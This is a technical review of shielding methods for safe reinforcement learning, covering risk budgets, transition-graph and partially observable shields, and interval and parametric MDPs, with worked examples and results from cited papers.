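Online shielding computes the shield while the agent is running, which saves work if the agent never meets most of the decisions that a shield computed in advance would cover. For example, a warehouse robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing. In the meantime, the shield works out which situations the robot could face there, given everything the other robots might do before it arrives. It builds a small model of these situations and the steps that follow, computes the risk of each turn, and blocks the risky ones by the time the robot reaches the crossing. If another robot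 commits to a route before then, the shield can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty.

The designer still has to decide which features matter, but the shield never has to build the whole fragment. In a two-player version of the video game *Snake*, the model must include the positions of both snakes, including their bodies, but can omit the apples they collect. An online shield for this game could look 17 steps ahead in less than a second. Computing time grows exponentially with the lookahead, and a calculation may occasionally take too long, so the method suits agents that can wait.

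### A guarantee for the whole run

The shields of Jansen and colleagues limit the risk of each action but not the total risk of a run. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) developed a shield that limits the total risk. Their shield requires the designer to know the safety-relevant fragment exactly, including its probabilities, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

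Their shield attaches a safety level q to each state, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there on. At the start, q equals the total permitted risk. Whenever the agent takes an action a, it also assigns a level α(s′) to each possible next state s′, subject to two requirements:

Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q, summed over the next states s′

α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

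Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from s′, and it equals 1 if s′ is unsafe. The agent therefore cannot take on more risk than it has left, and it cannot assign s′ a risk level that no policy can meet. If the agent chooses between actions at random, the limit applies to their average risk.

In the earlier four-step chain, each risky action has a 0.1 chance of disaster, and the total limit is 0.1. If the agent takes the risky action at the first step, the disaster state must have a level of 1, which uses up the whole limit (0.1 × 1 = 0.1). The other next state then gets a level of 0, so the agent has to take the harmless action at the remaining three steps.

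Any error in the bound β must overestimate the risk. Value iteration, the usual method for computing β, starts at zero risk for every state that isn't already unsafe and raises the estimates each round, so stopping early leaves them too low. The 2025 shield uses a variant that approaches the true risk from both above and below, and takes the upper value.

One of the tests was another version of *Pac-Man*, on a 15 × 19 grid with one ghost and coins in every position. Leaving out the coins reduced the model to just over 100,000 states. The limit on the probability of being caught was 1 per cent, in games of up to 1,000 steps. In all the test environments, the shielded agent stayed within its limit during and after training. It generally learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly where the direct route to the goal was dangerous.

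In a smaller test, the ancestor recipe could have reduced the model further. An agent fills a data buffer and may use a fast mode at most 20 times in 40 steps. The model had 462 states, enough for 21 buffer levels and 22 values of a fast-mode counter. Whether the agent breaks the rule depends only on the counter, and the counter depends only on its previous value and the agent's choice, so a safety model with 22 states would be enough.

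### What merging costs in reward

If the shield's model leaves out a variable that affects only reward, the agent stays safe and can still observe that variable, but the shield may be stricter than necessary. In their 2026 paper on robust shields, which allow for uncertain probabilities, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a shield built on an abstraction allows near-optimal reward, but their proof requires each sequence of abstract states and actions to match only one possible sequence of real states.

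The original six-state example fails this condition. Here, a cost of 1 counts as a violation, and the total permitted probability of a violation is 0.1. The shield can detect that the agent has moved from stage 0 to stage 1 but not whether y is 0 or 1, so it must give both states the same safety level. Since the agent is certain to reach stage 1, that level can be at most 0.1. The agent can then choose action a with probability 0.1 when y is 0, and it always chooses b when y is 1. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the best safe policy. To reach 0.20, it would need a safety level of one ninth when y is 0 and zero when y is 1.

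The loss is small here but can be much larger. Suppose that y is 0 with probability 0.1 and that b never earns a reward. The best safe policy chooses a whenever y is 0, which gives a violation probability of 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.1. Under the shield, the agent can choose a with probability at most 0.1 when y is 0, so its expected reward falls to 0.01.

In *Pac-Man*, however, the model can leave out the coins and still meet the condition. All the coins are there at the start, so the player's route determines which ones remain. If new coins appeared at random, the same route could leave different coins in the maze, and the condition would fail.

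Putting y back into the model would let the shield assign two different levels, but the designer would have to know p, or at least a range for it. A smaller model therefore requires less knowledge and computation, but sometimes leads to a lower reward.

### The work of writing the fragment

The recipe is easy to follow once somebody has listed all the influences. Listing them requires knowledge of the environment, and turning the list into a model requires different expertise. Pranger and Könighofer note that shield software takes models written in specialized languages such as PRISM, which many reinforcement learning practitioners do not know.

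The designer also has to program the observer function, which matches each observation to a state of the model. A mistake in this function can make the shield look up the wrong state even when the model is correct.

Pranger and Könighofer have automated both tasks for grid worlds. Their MiniGridSafe library extends MiniGrid, a collection of grid environments, with slippery tiles, actions that may repeat by accident, and other moving actors. A single command generates a PRISM model from the environment's definition. The model matches the environment by construction, so the user does not have to write an observer function. People can also read the model to check it.

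The generated model represents any other actors as opponents. In one demonstration, an adversary patrolled a fixed route and the shield allowed the agent no risk of being caught. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the adversary. Without the shield, the agent's reward stayed low and the adversary kept catching it throughout training. These results are averages over five runs.

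MiniGridSafe can generate the model because the environment is already defined in code. A physical robot or a chemical plant has no such definition, so people still have to decide which influences to include in the model. The shield software also has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to remove this limit and to generate models for other simulators, including one for robotics.

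Some of the work can be reused even without a full generator. Jansen and colleagues learned the behaviour of their ghosts and forklifts once, in small layouts, and used a script to combine it with the map of each larger maze or warehouse. For a new layout, the designer had to supply only the map and the starting positions, as long as the ghosts or forklifts behaved as they had in the small ones.

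## Is it enough to know which transitions are possible, without their probabilities?

A transition graph is enough to compute an absolute shield, which ignores probabilities, but not a shield that tolerates some risk. The graph has to be more accurate if the agent must also reach a goal than if it only has to avoid danger.

### Four states and two unknown probabilities

In this example, a robot can be on a path, on a ledge, on a patch of ice or in a pit, and only the pit is unsafe. On the path, going forward may take the robot to the ledge or leave it on the path, and going back leaves it on the path. On the ledge, going back returns it to the path, while going forward takes it onto the ice with probability q and otherwise leaves it on the ledge. On the ice, it can only crawl, which drops it into the pit with probability r and otherwise returns it to the path.

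Working backwards from the pit, the algorithm adds the ice to the dangerous states, because the only action there may end in the pit. It does not add the ledge, because the robot can go back. The winning region therefore consists of the path and the ledge, and the shield blocks a single action, going forward on the ledge. The calculation asks only whether q and r are above zero. Their values matter once the shield tolerates a risk of 5 per cent:

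| q | r | Risk of going forward on the ledge (q × r) | Absolute shield | Shield with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | blocks | allows |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2% | blocks | allows |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | blocks | blocks |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | blocks | blocks |

The absolute shield stays the same because any violation comes at the end of a finite sequence of possible steps, and that sequence has some chance of happening however small q and r are. To make the probability of a violation zero, the shield has to exclude every such sequence. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, note that being safe with probability one is the same as being safe in every possible run.

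With only the graph, the shield can't distinguish an unlikely danger from a likely one. A designer who wants to allow the action in the first row has to supply the probabilities or let the agent estimate them while the absolute shield protects it.

Tolerating risk has another drawback. Absolute safety has a single most permissive shield, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy alone. In the paper's example, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the states meets the limit, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. Each run visits only one of the states, so the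 shield has no way to distinguish the two policies. To guarantee the limit, it has to forbid the disastrous action in one of the states, which interferes with the safe policy that takes the action only there.

### Extra edges and missing edges

An edge in the graph is a possible transition. People can make two kinds of mistake when writing the graph, and these have very different consequences if the rule only forbids bad states.

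Suppose the designer wrongly believes that the robot can slide from the path onto the ice when it goes forward. The shield then blocks going forward on the path as well, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the ledge. Now suppose the designer overlooks the transition from the ledge to the ice. The shield allows the robot to go forward on the ledge, and the robot eventually ends up on the ice, where it has no safe action left.

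*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) states a theorem that a shield against bad states stays sound as long as its model contains every transition possible in the real environment. This condition is the requirement for a conservative abstraction, applied to a graph. The sentence introducing the theorem in the paper has the condition backwards, but the formula is correct.

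A designer who is unsure whether a transition is possible should therefore include its edge. Raskin and Sankur study cases where one strategy has to work in several candidate environments, such as a treatment for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. When the goal is to avoid bad states, a designer with two candidate graphs can likewise merge them and compute one shield from all their edges. This shield is safe in both environments, though it may be stricter than either requires.

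### When the agent must also reach a goal

An agent that only has to avoid bad states can stay safe without ever reaching a goal. Some shields therefore enforce a reach-avoid rule, which also requires the agent to reach a goal with probability one. Exact probabilities are unnecessary here too. According to *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017), the graph of possible transitions alone determines from which states the best policy reaches a target with probability exactly 0 or exactly 1.

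However, the environment is now random rather than an opponent. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that amounts to two rooms and a goal. From room A the agent always moves to room B, and from B it moves either back to A or to the goal. An opponent who controlled room B would send the agent back every time. If the move from B is random and leads to the goal with any positive probability p, the agent fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The agent therefore reaches the goal with probability one whether p is 0.5 or 0.001, but it needs an average of 2 visits to room B in the first case and 1,000 in the second, and the designer can't tell from the graph which case applies.

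This reliance on chance makes extra edges harmful. Suppose the agent starts at a fork with two doors. One leads to a slow but reliable route to the goal, and the other leads to rooms A and B and locks behind the agent. A shield computed from the true graph would block the locking door. If the designer's graph wrongly includes an edge from B to the goal, the shield permits that door, and an agent that goes through it moves between A and B forever. The agent never enters a bad state, because extra edges do not weaken the half of the rule that prevents this, but it never reaches the goal.

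Carr and colleagues therefore guarantee a reach-avoid shield only if the model has exactly the same edges as the environment. This requirement is much harder for the modeler to meet. If the modeler doubts that an edge straight into the goal exists, the cautious choice is to leave it out, since reaching the goal unexpectedly does no harm. For an edge to an intermediate state, neither choice is cautious, because including it may add a route that doesn't exist and omitting it may hide a danger.

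Merging rival graphs isn't enough either. In one of Raskin and Sankur's examples, the agent must eventually choose between two actions, and the right choice depends on which of two environments it is in. It can first repeat a harmless action whose outcomes have different frequencies in the two environments. With enough repetitions, the agent can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to one, but it can never reach one.

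Even with an exact graph, the shield cannot push the agent towards the goal. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every permitted action, for example by giving each a positive probability, but their proof gives no limit on the number of steps this takes.

### When the agent cannot see which state it is in

So far the robot has always known where it is. Often an agent receives only an observation that several states share. The standard model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds observations to the states and actions of an MDP. An agent that knew all the probabilities could calculate how likely each state is. With only the graph, it can still keep track of the set B of states it might be in. After action a and observation z, the new set is:

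B′ = {s′ : action a can lead from some state in B to s′, and s′ can produce z}

In fog, the robot cannot tell the path from the ledge. If it starts on the path and goes forward, it could then be in either place, so B contains both. The shield must now block going forward because the robot may be on the ledge, even though the action would be harmless on the path. If the robot goes back, B contains only the path, and the robot can go forward again.

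*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses an earlier result to justify working with sets of possible states. The result is that if two agents consider the same states possible, either both have a winning policy or neither does, whatever probabilities they assign to those states. The winning region is then a collection of such sets, and the shield permits an action only if every set that may result belongs to the region.

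The difficulty is the number of sets. Twenty states that look alike form more than a million different sets, and forty form more than a trillion. To avoid listing them all, Junges and colleagues use an algorithm that starts from sets that lie wholly inside the goal. A logic solver then searches for simple policies that safely lead there from other sets. The algorithm adds those sets to the region and repeats the search with the enlarged region as the target. It can handle models with billions of sets. If the search stops early, the region may be too small, which makes the shield stricter but still safe.

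*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same kind of region for agents that plan while they run. Its shield stores only the region and checks each action as the planner considers it, so it doesn't need a table of permitted actions for each set.

### The experiments of Carr and colleagues

Carr and colleagues combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network. They used six small grid environments:

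| Environment | Task | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle* | Leave a maze of traps with an uncertain start and step length | 37 | 2 s |
| *Refuel* | Cross a grid without a collision or an empty battery | 270 | 6 s |
| *Rocks* | Collect and deliver a valuable rock, not a dangerous one | 331 | 19 s |
| *Evade* | Reach an exit before a faster robot catches the agent | 4,232 | 142 s |
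| *Intercept* | Catch a robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 116 s |
| *Avoid* | Reach the opposite corner without meeting patrolling robots | 5,976 | 167 s |

Their main results are for REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that learns from complete episodes. They trained it for 5,000 episodes and counted at most one violation per episode. The figures are averages over the six environments:

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
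|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros agree with the proof. None of the experiments used a graph with a missing or invented edge, so they do not test whether people can write a correct graph.

In the last two settings, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that agents "remain safe" when the shield is removed after this initial period, but the violation counts support only a weaker claim. When the shield was switched off suddenly, the agents broke the rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes, though they kept earning more than agents that had never had a shield. They had never experienced the penalty for an unsafe action, because the shield had blocked all such actions. In the gradual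 version, the probability that the shield would intervene fell from 1 to 0, so the agents occasionally received the penalty while they still had some protection. They ended up almost safe, with 5 violations, but that is still too many for applications where a single violation is unacceptable.

The shield also made learning faster in most environments. In *Obstacle*, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. In *Avoid*, unshielded agents learned to hide in a corner and earned an average reward of −100, when the best possible was 991.

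Carr and colleagues also tested whether knowing the set of possible states would help agents without a shield. These agents learned faster but still took unsafe actions. In *Obstacle*, they also gave an unshielded agent the list of actions that the shield would permit, as part of its input. It performed worse than a shielded agent that was restricted to those actions but received only the plain observations.

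Ignoring probabilities had drawbacks in two of the environments. In *Evade*, the shield blocked some moves that would very rarely have caused a collision, and it improved the reward only marginally. In *Refuel*, the robot's movements are uncertain, and the shield sent it back to recharge whenever bad luck could have left it stranded. An unshielded agent that took the chance often reached its goal in under 13 steps. In very short episodes, it outperformed the shielded agent, which had no time to wait for a lucky run, but longer episodes removed this disadvantage.

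### Splitting the model into parts

The number of sets grows so fast that even modest grids soon become too large. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) therefore divide the model and compute a smaller shield for each part. They split the *Obstacle* grid into four quadrants. For *Evade* and *Intercept*, they use 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's.

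Each part also includes the states just across its border. The calculation treats a border state as the end of the run, since another part covers what follows. If a part does not contain the goal, its local goal is to cross into a neighbouring part from which the agent can reach the goal. While the agent runs, each small shield tracks the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields permit.

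The gain in computing time grew with the size of the grid. The limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours:

| Environment and grid width | Time for one shield | Time for the split version |
|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle*, 6 | 1 s | 2 s |
| *Obstacle*, 10 | 598 s | 55 s |
| *Obstacle*, 20 | over the limit | 1,605 s |
| *Evade*, 8 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| *Evade*, 16 | over the limit | 9,601 s |
| *Intercept*, 16 | over the limit | 4,601 s |

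The largest model that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu solved with a single shield had 10,368 states. The largest they solved by splitting, among those with a stated size, had 49,235, about five times as many. This is a smaller increase than they claim when they say that their method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier ones.

Agents with split shields committed no violations. During learning, 75 per cent of their runs succeeded, compared with 90 per cent with a single shield and 25 per cent with no shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95 per cent of runs. The violation counts for the single-shield and unshielded agents are identical to those from 2022, even though the earlier study averaged over six environments and this one used four, so they are probably not new measurements.

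The accompanying proof also doesn't show that the agent always has a permitted action, only that no permitted sequence of actions ends in a bad state. Suppose the designer puts the path and the ledge in one part and the ice and the pit in another. The ice is then a border state of the first part and is not bad, so the first shield lets the robot go forward on the ledge. Once the robot is on the ice, the second shield blocks its only action. To prevent this, the designer has to check that wherever the agent may enter a part, it can stay safe from then on.

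Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu chose all their splits by hand. They suggest that software could find splits by searching the transition graph for regions connected by few edges, which would also leave fewer entry states to check.

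## How can an expert write down uncertain probabilities as intervals or parameters?

For the robot on the ledge, going forward has a risk of q × r. A shield with a 5 per cent threshold needs some information about both probabilities before it can allow the action, but not their exact values. If an expert knows that neither q nor r exceeds 0.2, the risk is at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, and the shield can allow the action from the first step.

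An expert can write down uncertain probabilities as an interval MDP. This has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. An interval MDP represents a family of MDPs, one for each choice of probabilities that lie within the bounds and sum to 1 for each state and action.

If every lower bound equals its upper bound, the family contains one ordinary MDP. At the other extreme, the expert knows only the transition graph, and the probabilities may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A shield computed for the worst case then blocks the same actions as an absolute shield with the same lookahead.

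Brorholt and colleagues require the lower bound on the probability of every possible transition to be above zero, so that all MDPs in the family have the same graph. Whether a range starts at 0 or at 0.001 hardly matters over a few steps, but it can determine whether the agent is guaranteed to reach a goal eventually. In the earlier example with rooms A and B, the agent reaches the goal with probability one if the chance of leaving room B for the goal is at least 0.001, but if the range includes 0, the worst case is that it never arrives. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe a common remedy, in which a designer who knows that a transition is possible replaces the zero with a tiny positive number.

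### The worst case for one action

Suppose an action can lead to a crash, to a skid or to safe ground. After a skid, even the most careful agent crashes half the time. The expert has written down a range for each outcome:

| Next state | Risk from there | Range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | 0–0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Skid | 0.5 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Safe ground | 0 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

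The worst-case calculation starts with each outcome at its lower bound, which uses 0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4. The remainder goes to the riskiest outcomes first, so the crash receives 0.2, reaching its upper bound, and the skid receives the other 0.2. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35.

For the best case, the spare 0.4 goes to safe ground, and the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

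Using the upper bounds for both the crash and the skid would give a risk of 0.40. This would be wrong because it would leave a probability of only 0.4 for safe ground, which has a lower bound of 0.5.

Over several steps, the shield repeats this calculation backwards. Let m(s, h) be the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from state s over the next h steps. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. Otherwise:

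m(s, h) = min over actions a of [ max over P of Σ P(s′) · m(s′, h − 1) ]

Here P ranges over all the distributions that the expert's bounds allow for s and a. The agent picks the action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the probabilities. Because the ranges are independent, the opponent can choose probabilities for each state and action separately, which keeps the calculation fast. The opponent may also choose differently each time the agent returns to a state, so the result still holds if the wind changes during the run, as long as the probabilities stay within the ranges.

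### Robust and optimistic shields

A robust shield compares an action's highest possible risk with the tolerance, while an optimistic shield compares the lowest. With a tolerance of 0.20, the robust shield blocks the action in the table because its risk could be as high as 0.35, and the optimistic shield allows it because its risk could be as low as 0.05.

When no action meets the tolerance, the shields of Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the lowest. For example, if three actions have worst-case risks of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, the robust shield allows the first two.

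An optimistic shield may let the agent take a 35 per cent risk even though the designer set a limit of 20 per cent. Brorholt and colleagues still consider such shields because a robust shield can block so many actions that the agent never gathers the data needed to narrow the ranges. But if the shield has to protect the agent from the first episode onward, only the robust version keeps to the designer's limit.

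### A risk budget for uncertain probabilities

This simple kind of robust shield still limits only the risk of each action, so the risks can add up over a run. The 2025 shield described earlier solved this problem for exactly known probabilities by giving each state a safety level q, which acts as a budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend that shield to probability ranges.

As before, the agent assigns a budget α(s′) to every possible next state, and α(s′) may not be lower than β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from there. The difference is that the agent must now be able to afford these budgets under every distribution within the ranges:

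max over P of Σ P(s′) · α(s′) ≤ q

The bound β has to cover the worst case too. It must equal 1 in every unsafe state and satisfy this inequality in every other state:

β(s) ≥ min over a of [ max over P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′) ]

Anyone can check the inequality state by state without trusting the program that produced β. The designer also has to make sure that β in the starting state s₀ is no greater than the total permitted risk q₀.

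Suppose the risks in the table are the values of β and the agent has a budget of 0.40. The action uses 0.35 of it in the worst case, which leaves 0.05. The agent can raise the budget for safe ground from 0 to 0.1, because the worst case is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. Or it can leave safe ground at 0 and raise the budget after a skid from one half to two thirds. The agent learns which of these earns more reward.

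With a budget of 0.20, the agent cannot take the action outright. If it also has a risk-free action, it can choose between the two at random, taking the dangerous one with probability 0.20/0.35, or about 57 per cent. A shield that only compares each action's risk with a tolerance of 0.20 would never allow the dangerous action.

### Why the budget keeps the run safe

The soundness theorem states that if the agent follows the shield, the probability of a violation over the whole run is at most q₀, whichever probabilities within the ranges turn out to be real. There are two parts to the argument:

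1. **The agent always has a permitted choice.** Its budget is never below β(s). The inequality for β guarantees an action for which the agent can give each next state exactly β(s′) without exceeding the budget.
2. **The expected budget never rises.** An unsafe state needs a budget of 1. If a violation had a probability of 0.2, the expected budget at that point would be at least 0.2. An agent that started with 0.1 can't get there.

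The second theorem concerns reward. Let e be the largest gap, over all states, between β and the exact worst-case risk, and let

ε = e / (e + q₀ − β(s₀))

If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, a shielded agent loses at most 2Bε in expected reward compared with the best policy that is safe for every MDP in the family. For discounted rewards, where a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much, the loss is at most 2Zε/(1 − γ), where Z is the largest absolute value of a single reward. The theorem requires β(s₀) to be strictly below q₀ and assumes, as before, that each abstract history matches only one real history.

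For example, let the permitted risk be 0.10, β(s₀) be 0.06 and B be 1. With an error of e = 0.001, ε is about 0.024 and the loss is at most 0.05. With e = 0.00001, the loss is at most 0.0005, and if β is exact, the loss is zero. But if β(s₀) is 0.099, a careful agent needs almost all the permitted risk. An error of 0.001 then gives ε = 0.5, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 1.

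This result is compatible with the proof by Heck, Macák and colleagues that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and allow every safe policy, because the budget shield uses information from the agent that their shield lacks. In their example, with two equally likely states and a limit of 0.5, their shield can't distinguish a safe policy, which takes a disastrous action in only one of the states, from an unsafe one, which takes it in both. The budget shield can, because the agent must assign a budget to each state beforehand. A safe agent assigns 1 to one state and 0 to the other, which averages 0.5. To take the disastrous action in both, an agent would have to assign 1 to each, and the shield would reject that.

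### Why a fixed list of actions is stricter

A simpler way to limit total risk is to fix a set of allowed actions for each state in advance. The sets must be small enough that any combination of allowed actions keeps the agent within the limit. An earlier shield for interval MDPs works this way, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as sound but overly conservative.

The four-step chain from the first section shows the difference. Suppose the expert now knows only that each risky action has a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 of leading to disaster, and the limit on total risk is again 0.1. Two risky actions have a worst-case risk of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and three have 0.143. A fixed list can therefore include the risky action at no more than two of the four steps, and someone has to choose those steps before anyone knows where the risk will be worth taking.

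The budget shield lets the agent choose the steps itself and revise that choice during the run. After the first risky action, its budget is (0.1 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.053, and after the second it is 0.003. At a later step, it may still take the risky action with a probability of about 5.5 per cent.

### When several probabilities share a cause

Independent ranges let the opponent combine their worst ends, even if they all depend on the same unknown quantity. Suppose a robot on ice slips left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p, and the expert knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The robot falls into a pit if it slips left and then right in its next two steps, and it has no choice of action in between. Its risk of falling is p(1 − p).

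In an interval MDP, both slips have a range of 0.3 to 0.7, and the opponent sets both to 0.7. No real ice behaves like that, because a robot that slips left 70 per cent of the time slips right only 30 per cent of the time. The true worst case is p = 0.5:

| Model | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Robust shield with a tolerance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ranges | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | blocks |
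| One shared p | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | allows |

In a parametric MDP, transition probabilities can depend on each other because they are formulas, usually polynomials, over a few shared parameters. The designer gives a range for each parameter. Choosing a value for every parameter turns the model into an ordinary MDP.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with a third step. The probability of reaching the target is p(1 − p)q, with p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 17.5 per cent, but treating the ranges for p and 1 − p as independent gives 29.4 per cent.

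### Checking a whole region of parameter values

The ranges of the parameters define a region, which is a line segment for one parameter, a rectangle for two and a box for three. Region verification means proving that the risk stays within the tolerance everywhere in the region, which contains too many values to test one by one because there are infinitely many.

The usual method, parameter lifting, dates from *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), which applied it to models with millions of states. It gives every state its own copy of each parameter, so the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. If the formulas only rise or only fall as a parameter grows, the extremes lie at the ends of its range. An opponent picks one end for each copy, and standard software computes the highest risk the opponent can achieve.

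Like an interval MDP, this calculation ignores the shared cause, so it overestimates the risk. If the estimated risk is still within the tolerance, the region passes. Otherwise, the method cuts the region into pieces and checks each one. The copies can differ less within a smaller piece, so the calculation overestimates the risk by less.

For the robot on ice, the whole range of p gives 0.49, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.3. Two halves give 0.35 each, which is still too high. Four quarters are enough:

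| Range of p | Highest chance of slipping left | Highest chance of slipping right | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

A rough bound is often enough to verify a parameter region without splitting it. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) gives an example of a Markov chain with two parameters and a limit of 48/60. Parameter lifting gives an upper bound of 47/60, or about 0.78. This is below the limit, so the region passes immediately, even though the true maximum is about 0.63.

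### What region verification costs

Checking a Markov chain (an MDP without choices) with independent ranges takes time polynomial in its size. The exact problem is far harder with shared parameters, and Heck and colleagues place it in the same complexity class as proving that a polynomial in many variables has no real root.

One exact method computes a formula for the risk and passes it to a solver for polynomial inequalities. According to the 2022 survey, this does not work in practice beyond a few parameters. The formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. For example, if a chain's risk is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), the expanded formula has 2ⁿ terms.

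Parameter lifting avoids the formula, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The survey gives about 15 parameters as the practical limit unless the shared causes have little influence. Lifting can be slow even with one parameter. On a 33-state model of a randomized algorithm, it settled 64 per cent of the parameter range within milliseconds but only another 2 per cent in the rest of an hour. A polynomial solver settled 99 per cent in 15 seconds. Lifting was faster on a circuit model with two parameters.

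Heck and colleagues reduce the number of pieces by merging steps that depend on the same parameter before applying the ranges. In the ice example, this replaces the two slips with a single transition of probability p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.21 to 0.25, and no cutting is needed. With this change, their software took seconds to analyse some models with up to 100 parameters that the older method could not handle. The software also accepts formulas that rise and then fall, as p(1 − p) does, and ranges that include zero.

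Merging the slips works because the robot cannot act between them. If it could brake after the first slip, a shield would need the state in between.

### One policy for all parameter values

Once the agent has choices, the designer must find one policy that is safe for all parameter values. Checking parts of the parameter region separately can hide this requirement. Suppose that turning left leads to a crash with probability p and turning right with probability 1 − p, and that p is either 0.1 or 0.9. An agent that does not know p can do no better than toss a coin, which gives a crash risk of 0.5. A designer who checked the two values separately and chose the safer turn for each would wrongly conclude that the risk was 0.1.

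A safe procedure is to fix the agent's behaviour first and then check it on every piece. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) note in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* that finding the best behaviour is NP-hard even for two fully known environments and policies without memory, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The budget shield avoids this difficulty by assuming that the ranges are independent.

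In the 2024 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues also question whether the worst case is the right standard. A drone that has to be safe in every possible wind may take a long detour even on calm days. They therefore assume that the parameters vary between environments according to an unknown distribution, as the weather varies from day to day. Their method trains a policy on some sampled environments and tests it on others. It then guarantees, with high confidence, that the policy will fall short of a stated performance level in at most a fraction ε of new environments. Users can discard the worst few test environments to raise that performance level, but this also raises ε.

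This standard is sensible for an agent that will work in many environments, but the method can't provide a starting model because it needs recorded runs from each sampled environment.

### Turning parameters back into ranges

Schnitzer and colleagues' 2026 paper offers a compromise between independent ranges and a fully parametric model. The designer uses the formulas to tighten the ranges and then works with an ordinary interval MDP.

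Their example is a Mars rover that communicates over two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The chance of successful communication at each position is a known mixture of the two. Suppose an expert can state a range for two positions but knows nothing about a third:

- **Position A:** θ₁ lies between 0.8 and 0.9.
- **Position B:** 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ lies between 0.7 and 0.8.
- **Position C:** 0.25θ₁ + 0.75θ₂ could be anything from 0 to 1.

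The first two ranges limit θ₂ to between 0.5 and 0.8. Inserting the separate ranges for θ₁ and θ₂ into the third formula gives 0.575 to 0.825 for position C. But that calculation includes values that cannot occur together, such as θ₁ = 0.8 with θ₂ = 0.5, which would put position B at 0.65. Using only the pairs that fit both statements narrows the range for position C to between 0.6 and 0.8, even though the expert has no direct knowledge of that position.

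Schnitzer and colleagues compared several versions of this idea. All of them start from ranges estimated from the same 100,000 simulated runs, and each produces a lower and an upper bound on how well the best policy performs. The time limit was two hours:

| Benchmark | Separate ranges | Range for each parameter | Range for each formula | Parameter values chosen jointly for each state and action |
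|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, probability of success | 0.670–0.814 (4 s) | 0.618–0.828 (5 s) | 0.719–0.767 (6 s) | 0.725–0.761 (47 s) |
| Mars rover, probability of success | 0–0.797 (92 s) | 0.177–0.833 (137 s) | 0.488–0.515 (115 s) | over the limit |
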